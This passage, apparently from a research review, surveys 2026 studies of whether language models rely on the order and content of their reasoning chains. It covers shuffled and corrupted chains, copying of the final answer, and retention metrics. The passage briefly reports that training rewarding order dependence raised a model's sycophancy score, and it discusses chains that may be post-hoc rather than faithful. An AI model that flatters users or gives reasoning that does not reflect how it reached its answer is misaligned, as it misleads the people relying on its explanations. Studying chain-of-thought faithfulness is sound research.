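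The floor is the model's accuracy with no chain, given only the question and the prefix. To answer 11, it would have to do all five operations without writing anything down. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that a study of altered chains can be interpreted only if accuracy with the intact chain is clearly above this floor. Otherwise, answers that stay the same when the chain is altered may only mean that the model can solve the problem from the question alone.

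The floor varies by model and task, so it has to be measured for each combination. It was 0% on AIME for two of the three models Chen and colleagues tested, but between 35.9% and 47.0% for all three on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

Replacing the chain with random words tests whether the mere presence of text changes the score. For the school problem, the chain might become "balls 9 = the 48 need × pupils 18". On CodeElo, a set of programming contest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% without a chain and 20.6% with random words. On GPQA-Diamond, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 35.9% without a chain and 22.2% with random words. The two conditions are therefore different baselines, and a careful study reports both. Chen and colleagues drew their random words from the chain's own vocabulary, which can include the answer. Drawing words from other problems' chains would avoid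 this.

A foreign chain is coherent reasoning of equal length about a different problem. For example, the school question might come with five sentences about train fares that conclude that the answer is 36. The experimenter should count how often the model answers 36 as well as 11, since frequent answers of 36 show that the model is copying from the chain. Wang and Wei ran a related control with Wikipedia passages that matched the original chains in topic and approximate length. The passages produced almost no gain, so a relevant topic alone did not explain the benefit of the chains.

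Li and colleagues replaced only one step, using text of the same length from another problem's chain. They chose steps that the model wrote after it seemed to have settled on an answer. The replacement changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one in the same chain lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Without those two comparisons, the first result could have meant that the model tolerated text from another problem anywhere in the chain.

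Changing the content of the steps while keeping their original order tests whether the model uses that content. Garcia swapped plus and minus signs, as well as words such as "plus" and "minus", and raised numbers by one, which kept the length and grammar of each step. Liu changed each number by about 30% and excluded chains in which the correct answer remained by chance.

If the altered school chain ends with 20 − 7 = 13, the copier, the collector and the follower all answer 13. If the experimenter leaves the original last sentence in place, the copier's answer differs from that of the other two. Experimenters should run both versions if possible.

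A correct answer after an alteration is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored the chain, or it may have read it closely enough to notice the error in 4 × 12 = 53. The floor helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that cannot solve the problem without a chain probably used something in the altered one.

Removing a chain and falsifying it can also give very different results. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the chain with ellipses changed at most 20% of answers for 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Incorrect chains changed answers more often. On a task about spotting anachronisms, they changed more than half of every model's answers, although reasoning improved accuracy less there than on any other task, which suggests that a model can follow a misleading chain it did not need.

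For shuffles below the level of the sentence, Wang and Wei add a control that scrambles the question in the same way and leaves the chain alone. If the model performed equally well with a scrambled question, its tolerance of a scrambled chain would be weak evidence about chains in particular. In their experiments, intact blocks had to be much longer in the question than in the chain for the model to perform well.

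### Calculating retention

Raw accuracy after a shuffle is hard to compare between models with different ceilings and floors. Retention expresses it as the share of the chain's benefit that survives:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{shuffled}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{ordered}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy with the shuffled chain, with no chain or with the intact chain. If a model scores 0.90 with the intact chain, 0.72 with the shuffled chain and 0.10 without a chain, retention is 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775, close to the simple ratio of 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. If the model scored 0.50 without a chain, retention would be 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55, but the simple ratio would still be 0.80.

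A retention of 1 means that shuffling did not hurt performance, and 0 means that the shuffled chain was no better than no chain. Negative values are possible when a shuffled chain misleads the model. Values above 1 can indicate a problem with the ceiling, which is performance with intact chains. Liu obtained 117% for Gemma on one dataset and called it uninterpretable because the model did so badly with intact chains.

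Retention is undefined or unreliable when the chain provides little or no benefit. A model that ignores its chain has the same accuracy in all three conditions, so its retention is zero divided by zero. A model that scores 0.52 with an ordered chain, 0.51 with a shuffled chain and 0.50 with no chain has a retention of 0.5, but one or two different answers could change that value substantially. Papers should therefore report all three accuracies alongside the ratio.

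Normalized scores can use different endpoints. Wang and Wei's "gap recovery" measures how far blocks of *n* words raise accuracy from the word-shuffle level toward the sentence-shuffle level. If a word shuffle gives 0.50, a sentence shuffle 0.72 and three-word blocks 0.66, gap recovery is 0.16 / 0.22 = 0.73. With the floor of 0.10 and ceiling of 0.90 from the first example, retention for the same blocks is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. The two scores are close here by coincidence. A word shuffle has a gap recovery of 0 by definition, but its retention in this example is 0.50.

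Accuracy also misses changes that are too small to flip an answer. Yu and colleagues instead compare the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the ordered and shuffled chains. If the probability of 11 falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still answers 11 and accuracy is unchanged, but its natural logarithm falls by 0.46. This measure tracks the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct, so it can supplement accuracy but not replace it.

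## How much accuracy survives shuffling

Shuffling the lines or sentences of a finished reasoning chain usually lowers a model's accuracy only slightly. Two studies from 2026 compared shuffled chains with both intact chains and no chain, and found the main exception in programming problems. A third study reports that a few models change most of their answers when the order changes, but it lacks the comparison needed to interpret that result.

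### Lines, words and tokens

Chen and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters). Each model read its own reasoning chains: 300 for AIME (ten per problem), 408 for the programming problems of CodeElo and 198 for the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The table gives accuracy in percent when a prefix forced the model to answer immediately.

| Benchmark | Model | No chain | Tokens shuffled | Words shuffled | Lines shuffled | Intact |
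|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | OLMo | 0.0 | 1.3 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS | 4.0 | 3.3 | 62.2 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| AIME | DeepSeek | 0.0 | 16.3 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| CodeElo | OLMo | 7.6 | 12.8 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 55.9 |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS | 21.8 | 27.5 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek | 0.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| GPQA | OLMo | 35.9 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 58.1 |
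| GPQA | GPT-OSS | 44.4 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek | 47.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

On AIME, shuffling the lines of the reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most one point. Shuffling all the words did not lower accuracy for OLMo or DeepSeek but lowered it by 29 points for GPT-OSS. Shuffling tokens removed nearly all the benefit of the chain, although DeepSeek still solved 16.3% of the problems.

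The paper's abstract reports that shuffling lines lowers accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points, and its introduction extends this claim to all three models and all three benchmarks. The claim is wrong for CodeElo, where OLMo lost 9.6 points and GPT-OSS lost 6.9, retaining 80% and 76% of their intact accuracy. Assuming the intact and shuffled scores are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so OLMo's loss is hard to attribute to chance and GPT-OSS's is borderline. OLMo also lost 2.5 points on GPQA, but that amounts to five questions.

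Code may be different because the answer is a whole program. The prefix for CodeElo only opens a block of C++ code, and the model has to write the rest. If the chain contains a draft of the program, shuffling the lines puts the draft out of order, and the order of lines in a program matters. The effect of shuffling also differs between models. When Chen and colleagues left the lines in place and scrambled the words inside each one, OLMo's accuracy on CodeElo fell to 3.9%, while DeepSeek's was 65.7%, slightly above its score with intact chains. With all words shuffled, OLMo solved only one problem in 408, far fewer than it solved with no chain.

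The random-word baseline raises a doubt about the word shuffles. Its words were random draws from the chain's word frequencies, yet OLMo's accuracy on AIME was 0%, compared with 77.7% for shuffled words. Suppose the answer appears $k$ times among the $T$ words of a chain. The chance that $T$ random draws all miss it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right)^T \approx e^{-k}$$

which is less than 1% for an answer that appears five times. Random draws from a long chain's own frequencies should therefore produce much the same jumble as a shuffle. A difference of 78 points suggests that the random words came from a pool of many chains, or that the shuffle preserved more structure than its name implies. Software that splits text at spaces, for instance, would treat "48−3=45" as a single word and keep the whole equation.

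### Base and instruction-tuned models

Chen and colleagues concluded that tolerance of shuffling comes from pretraining. To test whether it came from reasoning training, which exposes a model to many long and untidy chains, they compared OLMo with its base version, which had pretraining but no instruction tuning. On AIME, the base model scored 78.3% with intact chains, 78.7% with shuffled lines and 78.3% with shuffled words. The tuned model's scores were all within a point of these.

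Neither the base version nor the tuned version of the model solved any AIME problem without a reasoning chain, but both scored about 78% with one. A base model has no reasoning mode, so it presumably read chains that the tuned model had written. We would expect these scores if both versions only reported the answer the chain reached, which takes no reasoning training.

On CodeElo, where the model has to produce more than a number, the base and instruction-tuned versions no longer match. Shuffling lines lowered the base model's accuracy by 15.3 points and the tuned model's by 9.6. Scrambling the words within each line hurt the tuned model more, leaving it at 3.9% and the base model at 35.0%. Whether instruction tuning helps a model handle disordered reasoning therefore seems to depend on the kind of disorder.

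### Fixed chains and blocks of words

Wang and Wei had one model, the generator, write a chain. They then placed this fixed text in the context of a second model, the probe, as though the probe had written it, and asked for the answer. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, including some in which a model read its own chains. Accuracy in those pairings was close to what the model achieved when it wrote the chain and the answer in one go, so the handover itself lowered accuracy little.

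Their main example is one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with 1,500 examples per condition.

| Version of the chain | Accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% | 0 |
| Words shuffled | 69.6% | 0.57 |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 0.83 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 0.98 |
| Intact | 84.2% | 1 |

To find out how much word order the probe needed, Wang and Wei calculated gap recovery for blocks of $n$ words:

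$$\mathrm{GR}(n) = \frac{A_n - A_{\text{word}}}{A_{\text{sentence}} - A_{\text{word}}}$$

Here $A_n$ is accuracy with shuffled blocks of $n$ words, and the other two terms are accuracy with shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Three-word blocks closed 8.7 points of the 13.9-point gap between those two levels, or 63%. Two-word blocks closed 45%, so three words was the smallest block size that closed at least half. On MMLU-Pro, two or three words were enough in all eight pairings.

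Gap recovery leaves out the largest contribution in the example. The chain's words in random order raised the score 19.7 points above the score with no chain. Restoring word order within sentences added another 13.9 points, and restoring the order of the sentences added only 0.7.

The effect of sentence order remained small across pairings. On MMLU-Pro, shuffling sentences lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult math problems with open-ended answers, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.1, with margins of error of about 4 points on each score.

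Word order mattered more in mathematics. In the same pairing as above, accuracy on MATH-Hard was 11.8% without a chain, 36.8% with shuffled words and 72.3% with an intact chain, so the shuffled words retained 0.41 of the gain. Four of the eight pairings needed blocks of five words to close half of the gap. By contrast, OLMo and DeepSeek lost no accuracy on AIME when the words in their chains were shuffled. This may be because Chen and colleagues used chains from reasoning modes, which tend to be long and repetitive. One example they print contains its final answer seven times.

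Wang and Wei argue that chains help mainly through their words and through which words are close together. Their controls with Wikipedia passages and scrambled questions count against the simpler explanations that topical vocabulary is enough or that the models are insensitive to word order in general. The scrambled questions are the less decisive control because a question usually gives each fact once, whereas a chain may repeat it, and repetition alone could make a chain easier to understand when scrambled.

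The results are also consistent with the collector, the imaginary reader that uses every step but ignores their order. A block of a few words can hold a complete fact, such as "45 are present". Wang and Wei marked the words in each chain that also appeared in the question or the correct option. On MMLU-Pro and MedQA, 64% to 70% of the marked words fell within spans of at most three words. Shuffling the text in small blocks would keep many of these spans intact, so a collector could still use them.

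### Models that change their answers

Basu and Chakraborty found far more variation between models. They shuffled the sentences of each chain three times and measured how often the answer changed. GPT-5.4's answer changed in 0.1% of cases on sentiment classification and 2.5% on GSM8K, while o4-mini's changed in 91% and 84%.

This study conflicts with the others less than these extremes suggest. GPT-OSS-120B was fairly stable both in this study and in that of Chen and colleagues. Its answers changed in 5.2% of cases on sentiment and 9.4% on GSM8K, and its accuracy on AIME fell by 0.4 points. The high figures come mainly from o4-mini and from Nemotron-Ultra, which changed 91% of its answers on GSM8K. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and Wei tested those models.

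Part of the difference could come from the measure. Let $b$ be the share of questions on which the model goes from right to wrong, $c$ the share on which it goes from wrong to right, and $w$ the share on which it swaps one wrong answer for another. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = c - b, \qquad \text{share of answers changed} = b + c + w$$

The change in accuracy can be much smaller than the share of answers that changed, because gains and losses cancel. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with edits to the problems rather than to a reasoning chain. After distractors were added, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Accuracy barely changed, although at least 29.4% of the answers were different.

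This explanation has a limit. If accuracy stays at $A$, at most $1 - A$ of the answers can start out wrong, and the model must gain as many right answers as it loses. The share of changed answers therefore cannot exceed $2(1 - A)$. A model with 95% accuracy, for example, can change at most 10% of its answers without a net loss. For o4-mini to change 84% of its answers on GSM8K and keep the same accuracy, it would have to get at least 42% of the problems wrong, which is implausible for a reasoning model on school-level arithmetic. Nemotron-Ultra did get more than half of them wrong, so 91% of its answers could change without any loss of accuracy.

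The prompts also differed. Chen and colleagues used an answer prefix, and Wang and Wei presented the chain as the probe's own response. In their published templates for testing steps, Basu and Chakraborty put the question and the steps into a new prompt and ask for an answer. A model such as o4-mini reasons privately before it replies, so it could solve an easy problem from scratch. That should make its answers more stable under shuffling, so the 84% is even more surprising.

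The study also did not measure how many answers change when the same prompt contains the intact chain, so its results have no ceiling for comparison. Comparing two of the study's measures on GSM8K suggests that this number could be large for some models.

| Model | Answer changed after removing one sentence | Answer changed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 2.7% |
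| Claude Opus | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 15.7% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 84% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 91% |

Removing one sentence leaves the rest of the chain in order, while shuffling keeps every sentence but disrupts the whole sequence. Such different edits would be unlikely to reduce accuracy by nearly the same amount in model after model. A simpler explanation for the similar results is that both columns mostly reflect something the two tests share, such as how a model responds to any chain in a new prompt or how often the software fails to find the model's answer.

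When Basu and Chakraborty showed o4-mini a single sentence from its chain on the sentiment task, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. The prompt included the review, and guessing at random between the two possible answers would have matched half the time. Empty or unreadable replies would produce this result if the software counted them as different answers, and they would also inflate the figures for removal and shuffling. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by giving the model its intact chain. Until someone does, the o4-mini shuffling result is weak evidence that any model depends on the order of its steps.

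### Rewarding order dependence

Yu and colleagues also used their log-probability measure to train a model. The model generates several responses to each question, and among the correct ones, those with a larger fall in log-probability after shuffling receive a higher reward. After this training, Gemma-3-4B averaged 46.8% on five unseen sets of logic problems and games, compared with 41.8% after training that rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

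When a hint in the prompt changed the trained model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain in 34.0% of cases, up from 20.2% before training. But its sycophancy score, measured with the same kinds of hints, rose from 0.106 to 0.218. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its chain is also more easily influenced by whatever enters the chain.

These gains do not show that the trained model needs its steps in order. A frozen copy of the original model calculated the probabilities throughout training, so the reward favored chains whose order mattered to that copy. The trained model may have learned to write more tightly connected text without reading it any differently.

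### Steps from another problem

Unlike shuffling, replacing a step with text from another problem removes information from the chain. Li and colleagues did this in 1,733 chains, at steps written after the model seemed to have settled on its answer, and found almost no average effect. They concluded that the model did not use these late steps.

The average combines effects in opposite directions. On PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems in which each inference depends closely on earlier ones, the swap lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. On a task of tracking objects as people exchange them, it raised accuracy by 9.7 points. If the model's answers did not depend on the replaced text, the swap would have no effect on either task. The late steps therefore seem to improve accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others.

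Swapping a random step also lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, even when nothing marked that step as redundant. This suggests that most chains contain enough repetition to survive the loss of one step. It also helps explain why shuffling does so little harm, since a model that can do without a step can probably also cope when that step is out of order.

### Shuffling as a check on other measures

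Some systems generate several answers to a question and keep the one the model is most confident in, based on the probabilities it assigns to its own text. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether these confidence scores reflect the logic of the reasoning. They sampled ten responses per question from three small models, shuffled the sentences within each response, recalculated the scores and selected answers again. If the scores depended on how one step leads to the next, the selected answers should have become worse.

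In the paper's results table, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell after shuffling from 51.8% to 50.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 32.0% to 30.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and rose from 32.4% to 34.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. The paper's text gives different averages, with even smaller changes. Either way, the scores seem to depend mostly on how fluent each sentence is. Some shifts on individual benchmarks were larger, including a drop from 52.0% to 44.4% for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond.

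This test needs its own baseline, the accuracy of choosing a response at random. For Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA-Diamond, Kim and Kim report 23.9% for random selection and 21.7% for selection by confidence with ordered text, so there was no advantage for shuffling to remove. Even where selection by confidence does beat random choice, the test measures only a score that researchers calculate from a chain. A model could use its steps to reach an answer even if that score doesn't depend on their order.

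Shuffling has a second use in research on unlearning, which means further training a model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge. In 2025, Martin Tutek and colleagues proposed unlearning a single step of a chain and then asking the model the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, they infer that the step reflects knowledge the model really uses. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues checked whether the unlearning procedure itself could produce such changes in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

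They ran the procedure on the real step, on the same step with its words shuffled, and on an unrelated step of similar length. With the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, the answer changed for 36.3% of questions with the real step, 24.7% with the shuffled step and 22.1% with the unrelated step. Unlearning the shuffled step therefore changed about two thirds as many answers as unlearning the real one. The shuffled and unrelated steps gave similar results, so most of the shuffled step's effect seems to come from disturbing the model at all, and only a little from the step's vocabulary.

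The score also counts a question if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so longer chains have more chances to count. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the scores for real, shuffled and unrelated steps all rose with the length of the chain. Researchers can use the shuffle to measure how much of an effect comes from the procedure, and then subtract it. An intact chain in the same prompt would serve the same purpose for Basu and Chakraborty.

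### Earlier work on demonstrations

Researchers altered the worked examples in a model's prompt before they altered the model's own chains. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found in 2022 that performance depended on the pattern of these examples but did not depend on much of their factual content. Wang and Wei describe a 2023 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues in which examples with invalid reasoning kept much of the benefit of valid ones, as long as they stayed relevant and consistent in structure. These results look similar to the recent ones, but the model in these studies still wrote its own chain for the new problem after seeing the flawed examples, so it could have learned the format from them and still reasoned properly.

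### From reading back to writing

Chen and colleagues suggest that if a model can read its steps in any order, it might also be able to write them in parallel, which would make reasoning faster. They acknowledge that they tested only the reading. The school problem from earlier shows why the ability to read steps in any order does not imply the ability to write them in parallel. A model cannot divide 45 pupils into teams until it has worked out that 45 are present. The steps are shuffled only after all five sentences have been written, when each sentence already states its own result and can be read in any order.

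A model can tolerate shuffling and still need its reasoning chain. OLMo and DeepSeek solved none of the AIME problems without a chain, but solved most of them when the chain's lines were shuffled. The chain supplied something the models could not produce in a single step, even out of order.

Testing the writing stage requires shuffling the chain before the model finishes it. An experimenter could stop the school chain after sentence 3, shuffle the sentences written so far, and check whether the model still writes 9 × 2 = 18 next. To separate order from content, the experimenter could also change the 9 to a 10 and check whether the next line becomes 10 × 2 = 20. If the model passes the first test and uses the altered number in the second, it depends on its earlier results while writing but does not need them in order.

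## How to separate the position of the answer from the reasoning

Most reasoning chains state the answer in their last step, as the school chain does with 11, and a full shuffle usually moves that step. If accuracy then falls, the model may have been unable to follow the reasoning out of order, or it may have taken its answer from the end of the chain, where a different step now sits. Stable accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model that can find the answer anywhere in the chain and copy it will score the same in any order without using the other steps.

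### Small models that copy the last number

Liu looked for copying in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using GSM8K problems that each model had already solved. Liu placed a chain at the start of the model's reply, added the "####" that precedes final answers in GSM8K, and let the model complete the line. Liu compared intact chains with two altered versions, one with every number changed and one with every number changed except the correct answer. In the second version, the school chain might end with the false equation 23 − 5 = 11.

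| Version of the chain | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number altered | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Every number altered except the answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Intact | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

These scores split the accuracy with an intact chain into three parts:

$$P_{\text{intact}} = P_{\text{altered}} + (P_{\text{answer kept}} - P_{\text{altered}}) + (P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{answer kept}})$$

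For Qwen, this gives 100 = 7.9 + 92.1 + 0. The presence of the answer contributes 92.1 points and the correct intermediate numbers contribute none. But Qwen already scored 100% when the answer was the only correct number, so correcting the others could not have raised its score. Liu therefore repeated the test with the base version of Qwen, which scored only 73.5% with just the answer correct. Correcting the other numbers raised that score by 2 points.

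The models could still use the intermediate steps when they had no final number to copy. Liu first replaced the answer with a wrong number and left the other steps correct. Accuracy fell to 7.6% for Qwen and 8.4% for Llama, and both models gave the inserted number more than 90% of the time. Liu then cut each chain just before the answer first appeared, which in the school chain would leave sentences 1 to 4. Accuracy rose to 39.9% for Qwen and 18.3% for Llama, compared with 10.6% and 1.9% without any chain.

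Most of this recovery required little reasoning. In about three quarters of the problems, a single operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence gave the answer, as 18 − 7 does in the school problem. Qwen solved 45.1% of these problems and 22.5% of the rest.

Liu also points to ordinary generation, where the models' answers matched the last number in their own chains at least 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answers were wrong. This is much weaker evidence of copying, because a model that makes an early error and uses the result in later steps will also end its chain on a wrong number and report it.

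### Position and wording

If shuffling lowers accuracy only because it moves the answer, keeping the answer at the end should restore it. In Liu's experiments, a keep-end shuffle recovered 99% of the accuracy that Qwen lost under a full shuffle and 93% of what Llama lost. Liu also placed the answer step in five different positions while shuffling the steps around it.

| Position of the answer step | Qwen | Llama |
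|---|---|---|
| First | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| A quarter of the way through | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| Halfway | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 68.5% | 76.7% |
| Last | 99.2% | 96.3% |

The jump at the end is much larger than any earlier change, so a gradual preference for recent text does not explain it. But a model that always copied the last number would score close to zero in every row except the bottom one. Qwen and Llama found the answer more than 60% of the time even when it came first, so they must have had some other way to recognize it.

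Wording is probably one clue the models use to identify the answer. When Liu added "Therefore, the answer is" and a wrong number after the correct answer, Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. A bare wrong number in the same place misled Qwen in 45% of cases and Llama in 26%. With "Note:" in front of it, the number misled them in 21% and 34% of cases, and when it was phrased as a correction ("actually it should be"), in 77% and 85%. The models seem to rely on text near the end that is presented as the answer. Following a late correction can also be reasonable, so these results show which statement the model follows more clearly than they show that it ignored the reasoning.

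When the added number was a subtotal from an earlier step, Qwen copied it 86% of the time and Llama 25%. This difference may explain why Llama keeps more of its accuracy than Qwen under a full shuffle, since a shuffled chain often ends on a subtotal.

A shuffle also changes the position codes, the rotations that mark each token's position. Liu tried to separate the effect of these codes from the effect of text order. With normal codes, shuffling lowered Qwen's accuracy from 1.000 to 0.687. With codes that skipped ahead by random amounts, accuracy was 0.357 for ordered text and 0.223 for shuffled text. Stretching all the codes evenly by a factor of 2.5 caused no errors in 66 problems.

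Liu's results support the conclusion that greater distance between tokens does not by itself explain the loss. They do not establish Liu's broader conclusion that the order of the text matters more than the position codes, because irregular codes lowered the score by 64 points even with the text in order, twice as much as the shuffle did. Liu attributes this drop to the model never having seen such codes in training. A better test would shuffle the sentences but keep each token's original position code.

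### The answer line against the reasoning

Garcia studied chains that end with a line such as "The answer is 11". As in other corruption studies, the experiment introduced errors into the first, middle or final third of each chain. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, errors in the final third lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, and errors elsewhere did no harm. The procedure raised numbers by one, which would also change the last line to "The answer is 12", so this drop alone doesn't show that the decisive reasoning happens at the end. When Garcia removed only the answer line, errors in the final third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76.

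The pattern reversed on 60 synthetic problems whose chains defined the important quantities early and did not restate the answer at the end. Errors in the first third of the chain cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while errors in the last third cut it only to 70%. Which third looked most important therefore depended on how the chain was laid out.

However, the answer remains in the chain after the answer line is removed. The school chain, for example, would still contain 18 − 7 = 11. This experiment therefore tests the effect of the line that presents the number as the answer, whereas Liu's alterations change the number itself.

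Garcia also combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer lines. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia emphasizes that a correct answer line nearly makes up for bad reasoning, while correct reasoning does not make up for a wrong answer line. Correct reasoning still helped when the answer line was wrong, raising accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one. When the answer line was correct, the reasoning had almost no room to make a difference, so an experiment that always leaves the correct answer in place would miss most of the reasoning's influence.

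Whether a model follows a wrong answer also depends on where that answer appears. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer on 59% of problems when it came at the end of the chain, and on 2% when it appeared in a header before the question. A model that copies its final answer from the chain may still have worked it out while writing the chain. When Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B's own chains and asked for an answer, the model was correct 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end.

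### Following a wrong answer at different sizes

In Garcia's experiments, larger models were less likely to follow a line stating a wrong answer when it came after correct reasoning. Some runs used a standard version of the line and others a more forceful one, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

| Model | Standard line | Forceful line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 100% |
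| Mistral-7B | | 98% |
| R1 model (7B) | 98% | |
| Qwen3-8B | | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | |

The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B includes answers with a stray minus sign and falls to 30% without them, but the model gave no correct answers under either count. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong answer on one of the 70 problems it could not solve from the question alone, so the decline with size does not come from large models solving the problems unaided.

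The models with 14 billion parameters range from 6% to 48%, so size is not the only factor. Instruction tuning reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B followed the standard wrong line from 90% in the base version to 59%, so the habit seems to come from pretraining.

The R1 model and Qwen3-8B produced all eight "semantic" gaps in Basu and Chakraborty's attention test. Both models depend heavily on a final answer line in math problems, and the test used a full shuffle. If their chains stated the answer at the end, moving that one sentence could account for part of the attention gap.

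### Placeholders that change the result

A deleted answer line has to be replaced with other text, and that text can itself affect the model's answers. Garcia first used the placeholder "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers, and its accuracy fell to 6%. Corrupting the final third of the chain, including the placeholder, raised accuracy to 16%, which could be misread as evidence that errors improve reasoning.

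Garcia then tried "The calculation above gives the result." Accuracy rose to 27.3%, still less than half the 60.6% the model reached with the original answer line. For Phi-3-mini, the same change of placeholder raised accuracy from 41% to 90%. Three other neutral sentences, tested on 500 problems, gave 61%, 70% and 75%, compared with 95% for the original line.

These differences make the size of the format effect uncertain. Garcia gives the placeholder used for Qwen2.5-3B's 4-point result different labels in two tables. The direction of the effect is more certain because it is the same in models and formats where the placeholder did less damage. For Qwen2.5-14B, replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence reduced the loss from errors in the final third from 17 points to 2.

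### Evidence that larger models do more than copy

Chen and colleagues hid every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning chains for AIME problems. If the model tolerated shuffling only because it could copy the answer, hiding the answer should have removed that tolerance.

| What the experiment hid | In order | Lines shuffled | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% | 0.4 points |
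| The answer | 73.3% | 71.3% | 2.0 points |
| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% | 5.4 points |
| All letters and the answer | 68.1% | 51.8% | 16.3 points |

Hiding the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model relied on it. But the chain with its answer hidden retained 69.3 / 87.3 = 79% of the original benefit, measured against the 4% of these problems that GPT-OSS solved without a chain. Shuffling still made little difference, since the 2-point loss is smaller than its standard error of about 3.6 points with 300 chains per condition.

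In the bottom row, where both the words and the answer were removed, shuffling lowered the score by 16 points, so order is not always dispensable. The model may use words such as "total" or "remaining" to work out what each number stands for, and without them the order of the equations is one of the few clues left. Order and wording can carry the same information, so a model may use either one without needing both.

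A hidden answer can also be easy to reconstruct. In one chain from Chen and colleagues' paper, the answer is 21 + 49 = 70, so a model that can't see the 70 needs only one addition to recover it. A 120-billion-parameter model can do that addition within its layers more reliably than Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 39.9% of much easier problems when the answer was missing. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because the larger model is better at the last calculation. Neither result shows that the model retraced the whole argument.

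Chen and colleagues next left the correct answer visible and inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer occurred. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% with ordered chains and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% with shuffled ones, so the model was not choosing the most frequent candidate. But 123 was easy to reject because it was the same in every problem and did not follow from any of the calculations. The test also differs from Garcia's, in which the wrong answer replaced the right one on the final line.

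Wang and Wei took reasoning chains for multiple-choice questions and deleted the sentences that declared an answer, which made up 3% to 11% of the words. For the pairing of models they report in detail, this made no detectable difference to accuracy on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, and lowered it by about half a point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. The result was the same when they also shuffled the remaining sentences. The chains had raised this pairing's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 58.3% to 84.3%, so a large drop was possible.

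Wang and Wei ran two further tests in case the deletion had missed some conclusions. First, they removed progressively more text from the end of the chain, and accuracy declined almost in a straight line. If the final conclusion had provided most of the benefit, accuracy would have dropped sharply as soon as it was removed. Second, they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, and the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. A chain can still make the right option obvious without stating it, for instance by ruling out the others.

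### Why the findings differ

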